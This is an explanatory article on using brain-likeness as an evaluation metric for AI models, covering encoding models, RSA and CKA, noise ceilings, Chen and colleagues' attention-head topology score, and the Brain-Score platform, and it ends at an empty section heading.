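# Brain-likeness as an evaluation metric for AI models: what it adds to explainability and what it cannot show

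## What brain-likeness means and how it is measured

Brain-likeness is the degree to which an AI model's internal organisation or activity resembles that of a brain, under some stated measure. Researchers have not generally agreed on a single measure. Neuroscientists began scoring models this way in earnest around 2014, when two teams found that networks trained to classify photographs had internal activity resembling that of visual areas in the primate brain. For most of the time since, they have aimed to find good models of the brain. Some researchers now want to use the comparison to learn about the AI model instead, as a result that evaluators could report alongside accuracy and that might help explain how the model works.

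Two equally accurate models can work differently inside. A brain-likeness score would be useful if it detected such differences, but whether it does depends a good deal on what goes into the score. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a second batch with an added penalty that pushed each internal unit to specialise in one digit. Both batches got about 98.5% of the digits right. The specialised networks sent different digits through more separate internal pathways, and they did somewhat worse on heavily blurred digits (28% correct against 32%). Yet two of the most common similarity measures, both of which researchers also use to compare models with brains, came out the same for the two batches.

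### Four things the word covers

People call a model "brain-like" on at least four different grounds, and a model can qualify on one while failing on the others.

Organisational similarity is resemblance between the connection patterns inside a model and those of brain networks. Measuring it does not require showing the model or the brain any stimuli. For example, *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places the components of language and vision models in a common space according to how closely their connection statistics match those of human brain networks.

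Response similarity is how closely a model's activity resembles brain activity when the model and the brain receive the same stimuli, such as photographs or a story. A "brain score" usually means a number that measures this similarity. Brain-Score, with capitals, is a public platform that ranks models by such numbers.

Behavioural similarity measures only whether a model gives the answers a person would give, including the mistakes. It provides little information about the model's internal workings. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) point out in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that two systems with very different internal representations can produce the same outputs. They add that a model with superhuman abilities counts as less human-like on this criterion, because those abilities distinguish it from a person.

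Biological plausibility is the degree to which a model's parts resemble the brain's. Anand, Sen and Roy (2021), in *Quantifying the Brain Predictivity of Artificial Neural Networks With Nonlinear Response Mapping*, describe work on artificial neurons that fire in discrete spikes as real ones do, learning rules that depend on the timing of those spikes, and layouts copied from neuroanatomy. Realistic parts often don't produce realistic activity. Feather and colleagues observe that spiking networks, though more biologically plausible than ordinary ones, often do worse at predicting neural responses or behaviour.

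Some people propose reporting brain-likeness scores alongside accuracy. These scores measure a model's organisation or its responses. A claim that a model "works like the brain" tends to be persuasive partly because it also suggests the other two senses of brain-likeness, so an evaluator should ask which sense the evidence supports.

### What the recordings capture

A brain score always compares a model with recordings of brain activity, and instruments differ a lot in what they record. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity indirectly, through blood oxygen. Active neurons draw in fresh blood, and the extra oxygen changes the blood's magnetic properties. The scanner detects this change, which peaks several seconds after the neurons were active. It produces one value per voxel, a block of tissue usually two or three millimetres across that holds hundreds of thousands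 of neurons. fMRI can cover the whole brain of a healthy volunteer, but it blurs activity in both space and time. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built at Meta that predicts fMRI responses to films. The recordings it uses have one brain image every 1.49 seconds, which the standard processing then reduces to averages over 1,000 patches of cortex.

Resting-state fMRI uses the same scanner but gives the volunteer no task. Even so, the signals in certain regions, some of them far apart, rise and fall together. A set of such regions is called a functional brain network. Researchers find these networks by correlating the signals of every pair of regions over time and grouping the regions whose signals are strongly correlated. The standard atlas that Chen and colleagues use has seven networks: visual, somatomotor (touch and movement), dorsal attention, ventral attention,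 frontoparietal, default mode and limbic. The default mode network is best known for being active when people let their minds wander. Because networks are defined by correlated activity, two regions in the same network are not necessarily connected directly by a nerve fibre. And because there is no stimulus, resting-state data can be used to measure organisational similarity but cannot show whether a model responds to a picture as a brain does.

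Single-neuron recordings come from electrodes in the brain tissue, mostly in animals. They are far more precise but cover far less of the brain. Anand and colleagues used data from macaques that viewed 3,200 images for a tenth of a second each. Electrodes recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing important for recognising objects, and from 88 sites in V4, an intermediate stage. For each site and image, the dataset holds one number, the average firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared. A claim that a model predicts "visual cortex" may therefore be based on 256 recording sites and a tenth of a second of activity per image.

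### Encoding models

The most common way to measure response similarity is an encoding model, a fitted mapping from a model's activations to recorded brain responses. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, set out the usual linear version for fMRI. With 1,000 photographs it would go like this:

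1. Show the photographs to a person in a scanner, and feed the same photographs to the model.
2. Extract the activations (the numbers that the model's internal units produce) from one layer. They form a matrix $X$ with a row for each photograph and a column for each unit. The responses of one voxel form a list $y$ with one entry per photograph.
3. On 800 of the photographs, fit a weight for each unit so that the weighted sum of activations comes close to the voxel's response. The usual method is ridge regression:

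$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The term $\lambda$ penalises large weights. Without it, the fit has no unique solution when a layer has more units than there are photographs, which is often the case.
4. Use the weights to predict the voxel's responses to the 200 photographs left out of the fit: $\hat{y} = X_{\text{test}}\,\hat{w}$.
5. Correlate the predicted responses with the measured ones. Repeat for every voxel and average the correlations to get the brain score.

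Holding photographs back in step 4 matters because almost any model with enough weights can reproduce the responses it was fitted to.

This procedure can miss several differences between a model and a brain. A correlation does not change if the predictions are all too large or too small by the same factor. The fit can also combine any mixture of units, so a high score does not mean that any single unit behaves like any single neuron. And the fit can give a weight near zero to anything the model computes that the brain does not, so this extra computation barely lowers the score. The neuroscientist Alex Williams concludes in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* that predictivity is asymmetric, meaning that a network may predict brain recordings very well while the recordings predict the network poorly.

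The choice of map also affects the result. Anand and colleagues replaced the linear map with a small neural network and kept everything else the same. For ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the average prediction error fell from 0.379 to 0.265. A more flexible map can find correspondences that a linear one misses, but it can also do some of the computing itself, so the model gets credit for work the map did. This is one reason most groups stay with linear maps.

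### Representational similarity analysis and CKA

Another family of measures requires no fitting. One of these, representational similarity analysis (RSA), is useful because nobody knows which unit in a model should correspond to which neuron or voxel. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) explains how RSA compares the response patterns to different stimuli within each system, then checks whether the similarities and differences match across the two systems. For example, if a photograph of a dog evokes a pattern close to that of a wolf and far from that of a teapot in both the model and the brain, the two systems agree on those relationships, whatever their individual units are doing.

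In practice one computes, for every pair of stimuli $i$ and $j$, how dissimilar their activity patterns are. A usual choice is one minus the correlation between the two patterns:

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(x_i, x_j)$$

A hundred stimuli give 4,950 such pairs. One does the same for the brain data, lists the pairs in the same order, and computes the rank correlation between the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA} = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\big(D^{\text{model}}, D^{\text{brain}}\big)$$

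Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, applies nearly the same idea with different arithmetic. Kornblith and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought it into common use for comparing neural networks. Let $X$ hold the model's activations and $Y$ the brain responses, with a row for each stimulus, and subtract from every column its mean. The linear version is then

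$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the two systems arrange the stimuli identically relative to one another. According to Williams, RSA and CKA are formally equivalent once RSA includes a similar centring step, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it may look.

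Rotating the whole cloud of activity patterns or enlarging it evenly does not change CKA. Stretching the cloud in a single direction does change CKA, but not an encoding model's score. For example, if a model has two uncorrelated units of equal variance, and a brain area carries the same two signals with one of them three times as strong, a linear map recovers the brain's responses perfectly. The brain score is therefore 1, but the CKA is 0.78. The scores differ because the encoding model tests only whether the information is present, while CKA also depends on the relative strength of the signals.

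That sensitivity to prominence can mislead. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that features irrelevant to the task can dominate an RSA comparison so much that two networks that do the same job look arbitrarily different. The digit networks of Bertram and colleagues show the opposite failure, where a score misses a real difference. The specialised networks had a CKA of 0.976 with the ordinary baseline, the same as ordinary networks scored, although a measure of how units group together fell from 0.96 to 0.50. In recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice, the same team found that a well-chosen 5% of the neurons was enough to bring RSA and CKA close to their maximum against the full population, so these scores barely reflect whatever the other 95% contribute.

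CKA is also biased upwards when there are many units and few stimuli, even for unrelated systems. This happens because random patterns over thousands of units all lie at about the same distance from one another, so any two sets of them have nearly the same arrangement. Brain experiments are prone to this bias because limited scanner time restricts the number of stimuli. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses the problem for brain data, and careful studies now use a corrected version of CKA. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) is fairly typical of current practice. Its main result is a correlation from an encoding model, and it uses RSA and corrected CKA to check whether the conclusions hold under other measures.

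### The noise ceiling

Show a person the same photograph twice and the scanner will give two different readings. Breathing, wandering attention and the electronics all contribute, and no model of the photograph can predict that part. The noise ceiling is the best score that any model could reach given how noisy the recordings are. If $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance in the response that the stimuli cause, $\sigma_\eta^2$ is the variance of the noise, and the researchers average over $n$ presentations, the ceiling on the correlation is

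$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\eta^2/n}}$$

A voxel whose noise has twice the standard deviation of its signal has a noise ceiling of 0.45 for single presentations and 0.65 for averages of three presentations. Without knowing the ceiling, a reader can't tell whether a low score comes from a poor model or a noisy recording.

Since nobody can observe the signal without the noise, researchers estimate the ceiling. A common method splits the repeated presentations into two halves and correlates the responses. If the halves correlate at 0.22, a standard correction for halving the data, $2r/(1+r)$, raises this to 0.36. This is the reliability of the data, the share of the variance that is signal. Its square root, 0.60, is the highest correlation a perfect model could achieve.

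Now let a model reach a correlation of 0.30 on this voxel. An author can describe the result in several ways:

| What the author reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw correlation | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Raw variance explained | 0.30² | 9% |
| Correlation as a share of the ceiling | 0.30 / 0.60 | 50% |
| Share of explainable variance | 0.30² / 0.60² | 25% |
| Correlation divided by the reliability (an error) | 0.30 / 0.36 | 83% |

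The model and the data are the same in every row. Both 50% and 25% are legitimate figures, but a reader who sees "50% of the ceiling" will probably think the model explains half of what can be explained, when it explains a quarter.

d'Ascoli and colleagues divide their correlations by the ceiling, correctly computed with the square root, and get an average of 0.54, but then write that their model "captures 54% of explainable variance". The correlation must be squared to give variance, so the figure is closer to 30%. The wording nearly doubles the apparent share of the brain's response that the model explains, though it does not affect the model's first place in a competition against more than 260 other teams. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses both conventions, dividing its brain scores by the ceiling and its variance figures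 by the ceiling squared. This is correct, but the two sets of percentages are not comparable with each other.

The error in the last row of the table is also widespread. Split-half reliability is the maximum explained variance, but researchers often treat it as the maximum correlation. In *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, van Bree and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and found that this seems to be the most common reading. This error sets the ceiling too low, so models look closer to perfect than they are.

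The ceiling estimate may be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, derived what the common estimators converge to and checked the results on simulated recordings, where the true ceiling is known. When the repeated presentations come from different people, as they often do in studies with films or stories, the estimates are too low, because people's brains express the same signal differently and the method counts some of that difference as noise. This may explain why models frequently score above the estimated ceiling. Where only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval. If the 0.60 above were such a bound, the score would be reported as "between 0.30 and 0.50".

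A noise ceiling also differs from the brain-to-brain baseline, which is the score for predicting one individual's brain responses from another's instead of from the model.

### What a score must do to serve as an evaluation metric

The proposals offer brain-likeness as an aid to explainability, the extent to which people can learn why a model produced an output well enough to predict or change what it does. Suppose an evaluator finds that a classifier answers "boat" because of the water around the hull. The evaluator can then predict that the classifier will fail on a boat on a trailer, and can retrain it with photographs of boats on land. A description of a model's internals that doesn't help anyone predict or fix its behavior may still interest neuroscientists, but it explains little to people deciding whether to use the model.

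A brain score has to be reliable to be useful. The same model should get a similar score, or at least keep its place in the ranking, with new photographs, new volunteers or different settings. The evidence for this is mixed. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) computed a version of CKA at eleven settings of its main free parameter and found that the rankings were largely stable. But Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator, so a CKA value from a sample of neurons and stimuli can differ systematically from the value for the full population. Two laboratories with different numbers of electrodes could therefore get different CKA values for the same model and brain area, even if neither made a mistake. The paper proposes a related distance that does have an unbiased estimator.

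A metric also has to be valid, meaning that it measures what it is named for. Repeating the measurement cannot ensure this. Individual Psychometrics' *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on psychological testing, explains that averaging many measurements cancels random errors but leaves a persistent bias unchanged. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

The validity of a brain-likeness score involves two separate claims. The first is that the score reflects resemblance to brains rather than something else that happens to raise it. Even the definition of the ceiling raises doubts about this claim. Maier and colleagues note that the standard ceiling counts everything reproducible in a given person's responses, including individual quirks, whereas a test of brain-likeness should count only what most brains have in common. The second claim is that resemblance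 to brains explains why the model behaves as it does. Good evidence for the first claim would not establish the second. Chen and colleagues concede that two networks can have identical values on their organisational measure and carry out completely different computations.

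## The case for scoring how a model is organised

Two image classifiers can be equally accurate even if one uses relations across the whole picture and the other relies mostly on small neighbouring patches. That difference could help predict how they will handle unfamiliar pictures, but it can't be seen from their accuracy. In the first version of their paper, from October 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed that evaluators also score brain-likeness, as an "organizational-interpretive metric". The score would describe a model's internal organisation independently of its task performance, and so help people interpret the model.

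Benchmark scores depend on a task, so no accuracy scale fits both an image classifier and a chatbot. Brain scores similarly depend on a set of stimuli. Chen and colleagues compute their score from a model's weights, without any pictures or text, so they can put vision, language and multimodal models on one scale. In people, the large-scale pattern of connections between brain regions varies with general intelligence, and it changes in Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia in ways that measurements of single regions miss. Connection patterns in models might likewise reveal things that local activity does not. The score had no significant correlation with accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, but this is not necessarily a problem, since a score that simply tracked accuracy would be redundant.

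Two papers from autumn 2026 support part of this argument. Both study attention heads, the components of a transformer that determine how much each part of the input draws on each other part. Transformers are the design behind nearly all current language models and many vision models. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that most interpretability tools are used to find the parts of a model responsible for a particular behaviour, which leaves few ways to describe a model before choosing a behaviour to study. They ran 50,000 tokens of varied text through the language model Llama-3.1-8B, recorded how strongly each of its 1,024 heads was active on each token, and grouped the heads whose activity rose and fell together. In this model, sets of four heads share some of their weights. The grouping procedure did not use that information, yet on average it put 79.5% of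 each set in the same group, against 68.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels.

*Looking Inside LLMs* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) links organisation to performance. The researchers measured "small-world" organisation, in which a node's neighbours tend to be linked to one another but any two nodes are only a few steps apart. Language models with more of it did better on a reasoning test, and both measures rose as a single model was trained. The training result is weak evidence, because training could raise both without either affecting the other. The pruning experiment is more convincing. The researchers deleted weights from six models but spared the heads whose links were concentrated within one group. The pruned models predicted text better than models pruned by competing methods, with up to 20% lower error on the standard measure.

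So an evaluator can learn something useful from a description of a model's organisation. But neither paper compares the model with a brain, and the case for using a brain as the reference needs other support. Huang and colleagues compare the model with random graphs that have the same number of links per node, and Li and colleagues write that they borrow the analysis methods of neuroscience without making biological claims.

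### Earlier proposals

*A Neurobiological Evaluation Metric for Neural Network Model Search* (Blanchard, RichardWebster and colleagues, 2018) proposed evaluating models by their resemblance to brains before Chen and colleagues did. It introduced a "human-model similarity" score for choosing among candidate networks. The score uses RSA to compare a network's responses to 92 images with those in the object-recognition cortex of four people. The team tested it on 95 versions of PredNet with randomly chosen settings. PredNet learns by predicting the next frame of a video. The ten versions most similar to the human data matched objects correctly 46% of the time, against an average of 37% for all 95, and their frame predictions had about a tenth of the average error. Blanchard and colleagues hoped the score would help developers find networks that generalise well, but did not offer it as an explanation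 of how a network works.

*How far is brain-inspired artificial intelligence away from brain?* (2022), a short review in Frontiers in Neuroscience, links brain-likeness to explanation. It describes neuroscience as having moved from "guide" to "judge", from supplying designs for AI models to supplying a standard for assessing them. It proposes a loop in which researchers give a model and human volunteers the same task, compare their activity, adjust the model's layers to reduce the difference, and check whether its behaviour has become more human-like. The review calls this resemblance to the brain "neurobiological explainability". Under that definition, a brain-like model counts as explainable even if nobody can predict what it will do.

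Both of these earlier proposals need shared stimuli. Chen and colleagues removed that requirement, at the cost of a fairly long chain of processing.

### How the score works

On the brain side, Chen and colleagues used resting-state fMRI from 1,042 adults aged 18 to 35, drawn from one American and one Chinese public dataset. They divided each person's cortex into 136 regions, correlated the signals of every pair of regions, and averaged the correlations across people. They then used a single brain atlas to assign each region to one of the seven standard functional networks, and dropped the negative correlations. This made each network a graph, with regions as nodes and links weighted by the strength of correlation.

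On the model side they built one graph for every attention head. Its nodes are positions in the input: 197 for a vision model, nearly all of them patches of the image, and 50 for a language model. A head normally decides how much position $i$ should draw on position $j$ by comparing a "query" computed from whatever is at $i$ with a "key" computed from whatever is at $j$. Chen and colleagues left out the content and used only the position embeddings, the vectors that tell a model where each item sits:

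$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(PW_Q)(PW_K)^\top + R}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

$P$ holds the position embeddings, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's learned query and key weights, $d$ is the length of its query vectors, and $R$ is an extra term for models that encode relative distance. The softmax turns each row into proportions that sum to 1. The paper then rescales the weights to run from almost 0 to almost 1, and averages each link with its reverse to make the graph undirected.

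They summarised every graph, brain or model, with five numbers:

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Average clustering coefficient | How often a node's neighbours also link to one another |
| Modularity | How cleanly the graph divides into densely linked groups |
| Degree standard deviation | How much nodes differ in their total connections |
| Average shortest path length | The average length of the shortest route between two nodes |
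| Global efficiency | The average of one divided by the length of that route |

After standardising the five numbers, so that no measure dominates because of its units, they compared each head with each brain network by cosine similarity:

$$s = \frac{v_{\text{head}} \cdot v_{\text{network}}}{\lVert v_{\text{head}} \rVert \, \lVert v_{\text{network}} \rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 when the two lists of five numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Each head gets seven similarities, one for each brain network, which are its coordinates in what the paper's first version called the "Brain-like Space".

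To reduce seven coordinates to one, the authors used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the heads differ most. That direction accounted for 82.77% of the variance, which means that the seven similarities mostly rise and fall together. A head's own score is its position along this direction, and the model's score is the sum over all its heads:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} s^{(\ell,h)} \cdot u_1$$

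where $s^{(\ell,h)}$ holds the seven similarities of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $u_1$ is the direction of greatest variation.

### Results for 151 models

Chen and colleagues applied this procedure to 62,480 heads from 151 models. The heads formed a continuous arc in the space, and the researchers divided this arc into four clusters, from C1 (least similar to the brain networks) to C4 (most similar).

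| Type of model | Where its heads fell |
|---|---|
| Language models and the language parts of multimodal models | 52.8% to 89.2% in C4, depending on the category |
| Vision parts of multimodal models with rotary position encoding | 96.6% in C4 |
| Vision parts of other multimodal models | Mostly C1 to C3 |
| Standard vision transformers | Mixed |
| Vision models trained to capture the meaning of a whole image | Leaning towards C4 |
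| Vision models trained to reconstruct local detail | Leaning towards C1 and C2 |

The last two rows are the best evidence that the score reflects something about training. MAE, a vision model that learns by filling in hidden pixels in images, fell in C1. DINO and DINOv3, which learn to give consistent descriptions of different views of the same image, scored far higher. DINOv2, the version between them, scored lower than either, which Chen and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that DINOv2's training on individual patches and high-resolution images pushed its heads towards local detail.

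They also counted the heads that "match" a brain network, meaning that their cosine similarity to it passes a threshold. The first version used thresholds of 0.8 and 0.6. In DINO, DINOv3 and BEiT, all trained on whole-image meaning, between 89.6% and 100% of heads matched some network. The figure was 78.5% for a standard vision transformer and 47.9% for DeiT3, which was trained on images with local alterations such as blurring. In the related DeiT models, which learned partly by imitating an older type of network, the share of matching heads fell as the models got larger.

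The distributions of matched heads looked nearly the same in base models and in versions fine-tuned for particular tasks, for following instructions or for chat. The paper concludes that pretraining largely fixes this kind of organisation. That helps a developer who wants a stable fingerprint of how a model was pretrained, but it is a serious limitation for an evaluator. Instruction tuning turns a system that continues text into one that answers requests and sometimes refuses them, and a score that barely changes as a result can't explain the difference in behaviour.

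### Problems in the construction

Several weaknesses follow from the published formulas alone. The simplest is that the score is a sum, so it depends on how many heads a model has. If the average head scores −0.5, a vision transformer of the usual "base" size, with 144 heads, gets −72, while the "large" size, with 384 heads, gets −192, although its heads are no less brain-like. The published totals for ten example vision models run from −198.8 to 8.68, and −198.8 could mean 144 heads averaging −1.38 or 384 heads averaging −0.52. Dividing by the number of heads would fix this. The cluster shares and the percentages of matching heads don't have this problem, so the odd result for DeiT can't be an artefact of the sum.

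The direction $u_1$ also depends on which models are in the sample. Adding fifty new models and rerunning the analysis would shift the direction of greatest variation and change the score of every model already in the study.

A less obvious problem is that nodes represent different things in the two kinds of graph. In the brain graphs a node is a piece of cortex, while in the model graphs it is a position in the input, such as the top left corner of an image. Each model graph covers a single head, so the score does not measure how heads connect to one another, which is what most people would understand by the organisation of a model. Li et al. and Huang et al. both use heads as nodes, which is closer to how neuroscientists use brain regions.

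Leaving out the content also makes the formula less informative about heads that respond mainly to what the items are. A head that links a pronoun to the name it refers to has to find that name wherever it occurs, so position embeddings alone would reveal little about the head. The formula also feeds the same raw embeddings into every layer, whereas in a working model the twelfth layer receives the output of the first eleven. Finally, rescaling can exaggerate faint patterns. If a head draws almost equally on all 197 positions, with differences of one percent, its link weights end up spread over the same range as those of a head with strong preferences.

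### Borrowed position embeddings

Most current language models lack the position embeddings that the formula requires. They instead use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. For these models, Chen and colleagues borrowed the embeddings of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, or of ViT-base, an early vision transformer. They used interpolation to stretch or compress each vector to the length the new model needed, then rescaled it.

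The result is hard to interpret. A model's query and key weights are trained to work with that model's own internal representations, and GPT-2's are different. The numbers in an embedding also have no natural order, so interpolating between them doesn't make sense as it would for a photograph, where neighbouring values are related. These problems affect the eight of the study's ten language model families that use rotary encoding, which is all of them except GPT-2 and BERT.

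The substitution could also account for some of the headline comparisons. The vision parts of multimodal models were mostly in C1 to C3 without rotary encoding and 96.6% in C4 with it, but the models with rotary encoding are also the ones scored with borrowed embeddings. The same doubt applies to the DINO family. DINOv3 uses rotary encoding and DINOv2 does not, so under the stated procedure their graphs were produced in different ways. The paper's explanation, that training on patches lowered DINOv2's score, fits poorly because DINOv3 kept that part of the training.

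In a later revision of the paper, Chen and colleagues tested the substitution on two models from the Qwen family. They replaced the borrowed embeddings with a mathematical wave pattern, shuffled embeddings and random numbers, and they also used real attention patterns averaged over many inputs. The seven similarities stayed highly consistent throughout. The agreement with real attention is reassuring, at least for these two models. Chen and colleagues take the agreement with random numbers as evidence that the learned weights drive the result. But if random vectors give the same result as position vectors, the graph may contain little information about position, which it was meant to capture.

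Their measure of consistency is also lenient. It is the cosine between two lists of seven similarities, and a cosine ignores overall size. A head with a similarity of 0.9 to every network and one with 0.3 to every network would count as perfectly consistent with each other.

### What five numbers can distinguish

Graphs with clearly different structures can be identical on several standard summary statistics. *Same Stats, Different Graphs (Graph Statistics and Why We Need Graph Drawings)* (2018) shows how to find such graphs. A follow-up, *Same Stats, Different Graphs* (2019), found many more cases and left open which set of statistics would always tell two graphs apart.

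Four of the five measures agree exactly for one classic pair of graphs. The first has the sixteen squares of a four-by-four chessboard as its nodes and links any two in the same row or column. The second, the Shrikhande graph, also has sixteen nodes. Both graphs have six links per node, a clustering coefficient of 0.4, an average path length of 1.6 and a global efficiency of 0.7. However, only the chessboard graph contains groups of four nodes that all link to one another.

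The method has fewer than five independent numbers per head. Chen and colleagues report that clustering, path length and efficiency correlate strongly across the heads, and they estimate that their space has effectively two dimensions. With fewer independent numbers, a head is more likely to match a brain network by chance. If a head's five standardised numbers pointed in a random direction, it would pass the 0.8 threshold for a given network about 3% of the time and the 0.6 threshold about 10% of the time. With three independent numbers, the chances rise to 10% and 20%. Each head also has seven networks it could match, which raises the chance of at least one match further. A figure such as 78.5% is probably still above chance at the 0.8 threshold, but readers need to know the chance level and which threshold applies to judge by how much.

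### Controls

A negative control is a comparison with the supposed correspondence removed. If the score stays high, it was measuring something other than that correspondence. The first version of the paper reported no negative controls using random graphs or untrained models.

The revision adds comparisons with random graphs. For each brain network, it uses 1,000 scrambled versions of each of three kinds. The loosest kind keeps only the number of regions, the number of links and their weights, while the strictest also keeps the exact number of links at every region. In every category of model, the heads resembled the real brain networks significantly more than they resembled the scrambled ones. The revision also recomputes the five measures relative to random graphs of the same size and density as each head's own graph, since a graph with 197 nodes and a brain network with about twenty could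 score differently just because of their size and density.

This shows that the similarity does not come merely from the size of the graphs or their number of links, but it is a weak test of likeness to brains. Many real networks are more clustered than random ones, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that social and transport networks share the properties they measure. A map of airline routes might well pass the same test. Even the vision models trained on local detail, which the score ranks as least brain-like, passed it.

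The revision attributes the patterns to learned weights, but it still lacks the most important control for that interpretation, an untrained model. Running the same architectures with random weights through the same procedure would show where their heads fall. If they also landed in C4, the score would reflect the architecture or the processing of the graphs rather than anything a model had learned. The differences between training methods suggest that training also contributes, but without the control nobody can tell how much of a given score comes from it.

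### What the authors now claim

Chen and colleagues are more cautious in the revision, where they replace "brain-likeness" with "topological alignment" and don't claim that models and brains that match share a mechanism. They list other limits. The borrowed embeddings may introduce artefacts. The models differ in training data, computing budget and architecture at the same time, so the comparisons can't show what caused a difference in score. Many of the 151 models are different sizes of the same design, so there are fewer than 151 independent cases. Chen and colleagues don't know whether raising the score would improve a model, but they still present the measure as an additional way to evaluate models, separate from benchmark performance.

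The first version also called for standardisation. The brain graphs are averages over 1,042 people, and the paper doesn't score any individual's brain on the same scale, so the model scores have no human reference point. If individuals differ a lot from the group average, a model that scores well below it might still fall within the human range.

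## The case for judging models against the similarity between two brains

Brains differ from one another, so even a perfect model of one person's visual cortex would not match another person's exactly. This suggests judging brain-likeness scores against how well one brain matches another. If a model predicts a monkey's neural responses as well as a second monkey's brain does, the recordings give little reason to call the model less brain-like than the second monkey's brain. Several neuroscientists defend brain-likeness as a target on these terms. They want researchers to measure response similarity on many datasets and require a model to come as close to a brain as another brain does. Brain-Score, the public ranking platform, supplies the datasets but sets no pass mark.

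### Brain-Score

Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018), in *Brain-Score*, asked whether image classifiers were becoming more brain-like as they became more accurate. They combined three benchmarks, each with a dataset and a measure. Two use the recordings from V4 and inferior temporal cortex that Anand and colleagues also used. The recordings come from two macaques that saw each image about 50 times. For these benchmarks, Schrimpf and colleagues fit an encoding model and take the median correlation across recording sites on held-out images.

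The third benchmark is behavioural. Online volunteers saw a picture for a tenth of a second, then chose which of two objects it had shown. The researchers used the answers to work out how hard it was to pick the right object in each picture over each wrong alternative. If people mistake one photograph of a dog for a bear unusually often, a model gets credit for making the same mistake, so a classifier that is always right cannot get a perfect score.

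The overall Brain-Score was the average of the three results. Schrimpf and colleagues warned that averaging might disadvantage scores with little variation. If all models' neural scores lie between 0.45 and 0.50, for example, while their behavioural scores run from 0.2 to 0.6, the average will rank the models mostly by behaviour. Something similar has happened on the platform, where behavioural scores account for 95% of the variance in the overall score and neural scores for only 33%, according to *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024). These shares overlap, so they can add up to more than 100%. An evaluator who wants to know about a model's internals should therefore look at the neural scores separately.

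### How the platform works now

Brain-Score began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at MIT. MIT Quest for Intelligence, which develops it with the Swiss university EPFL, describes it as a platform that compares vision and language models with brain activity and human choices across dozens of datasets. Other researchers can add their own datasets and measures, but they can run only the public benchmarks on their own computers. To get a score on the full set, they have to submit the model through the website, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test data.

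The comparison also requires matching a layer of the model to each brain region. The platform tests the candidate layers on a public dataset for each region, keeps the layer that predicts best, and uses it for the region's other benchmarks. Choosing a layer on the test data would inflate the score, because the best of fifteen layers would score highest partly by chance. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, avoided the choice by designing CORnet-S, a network with four parts that they assigned in advance to four visual areas.

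The platform then adjusts the result for noise. An example in an older copy of Brain-Score's documentation has a raw correlation of 0.428 and a ceiling of 0.749. The final score is the square of their ratio, 0.326. But the 2018 paper computes the consistency of the neural data as a corrected split-half reliability. If the 0.749 is also a reliability, only the correlation should be squared, and the model explains 24% of the explainable variance instead of 33%.

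The newer language benchmarks need a different ceiling, because volunteers often hear a story only once. Maier and colleagues describe the method that Brain-Score uses. Researchers predict one person's responses from those of a pool of other people, repeat this with pools of different sizes $n$, and fit a curve:

$$\text{ceiling}(n) = \text{ceiling}_\infty\,(1 - e^{-n/\tau})$$

Here $\tau$ sets how quickly the curve levels off, and $\text{ceiling}_\infty$, the estimate for an infinitely large pool, is used as the ceiling. This method already compares brains, but it compares one brain with a pool of others instead of with a single other brain.

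Brain-Score is in active use. BERG, a toolkit for simulating brain responses, offers hundreds of the platform's vision models for reuse (*brainscore vision*). *BBScore* (Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari, 2026), from Stanford, presents a similar framework with more than 60 models for images, video and language. MIT's list of recent studies that use Brain-Score includes critical ones. One, from August 2026, reports that networks that score well on a Brain-Score test of Gestalt perception (seeing separate parts as a whole) do not process Gestalts as people do.

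Schrimpf and colleagues called Brain-Score a benchmark for the brain sciences, and did not claim that it would lead to better machine learning models. A ranking may be enough for neuroscientists who want the best available model of a brain region. An evaluator deciding whether a model is brain-like also needs to know what score would count as brain-like.

### The NeuroAI Turing Test

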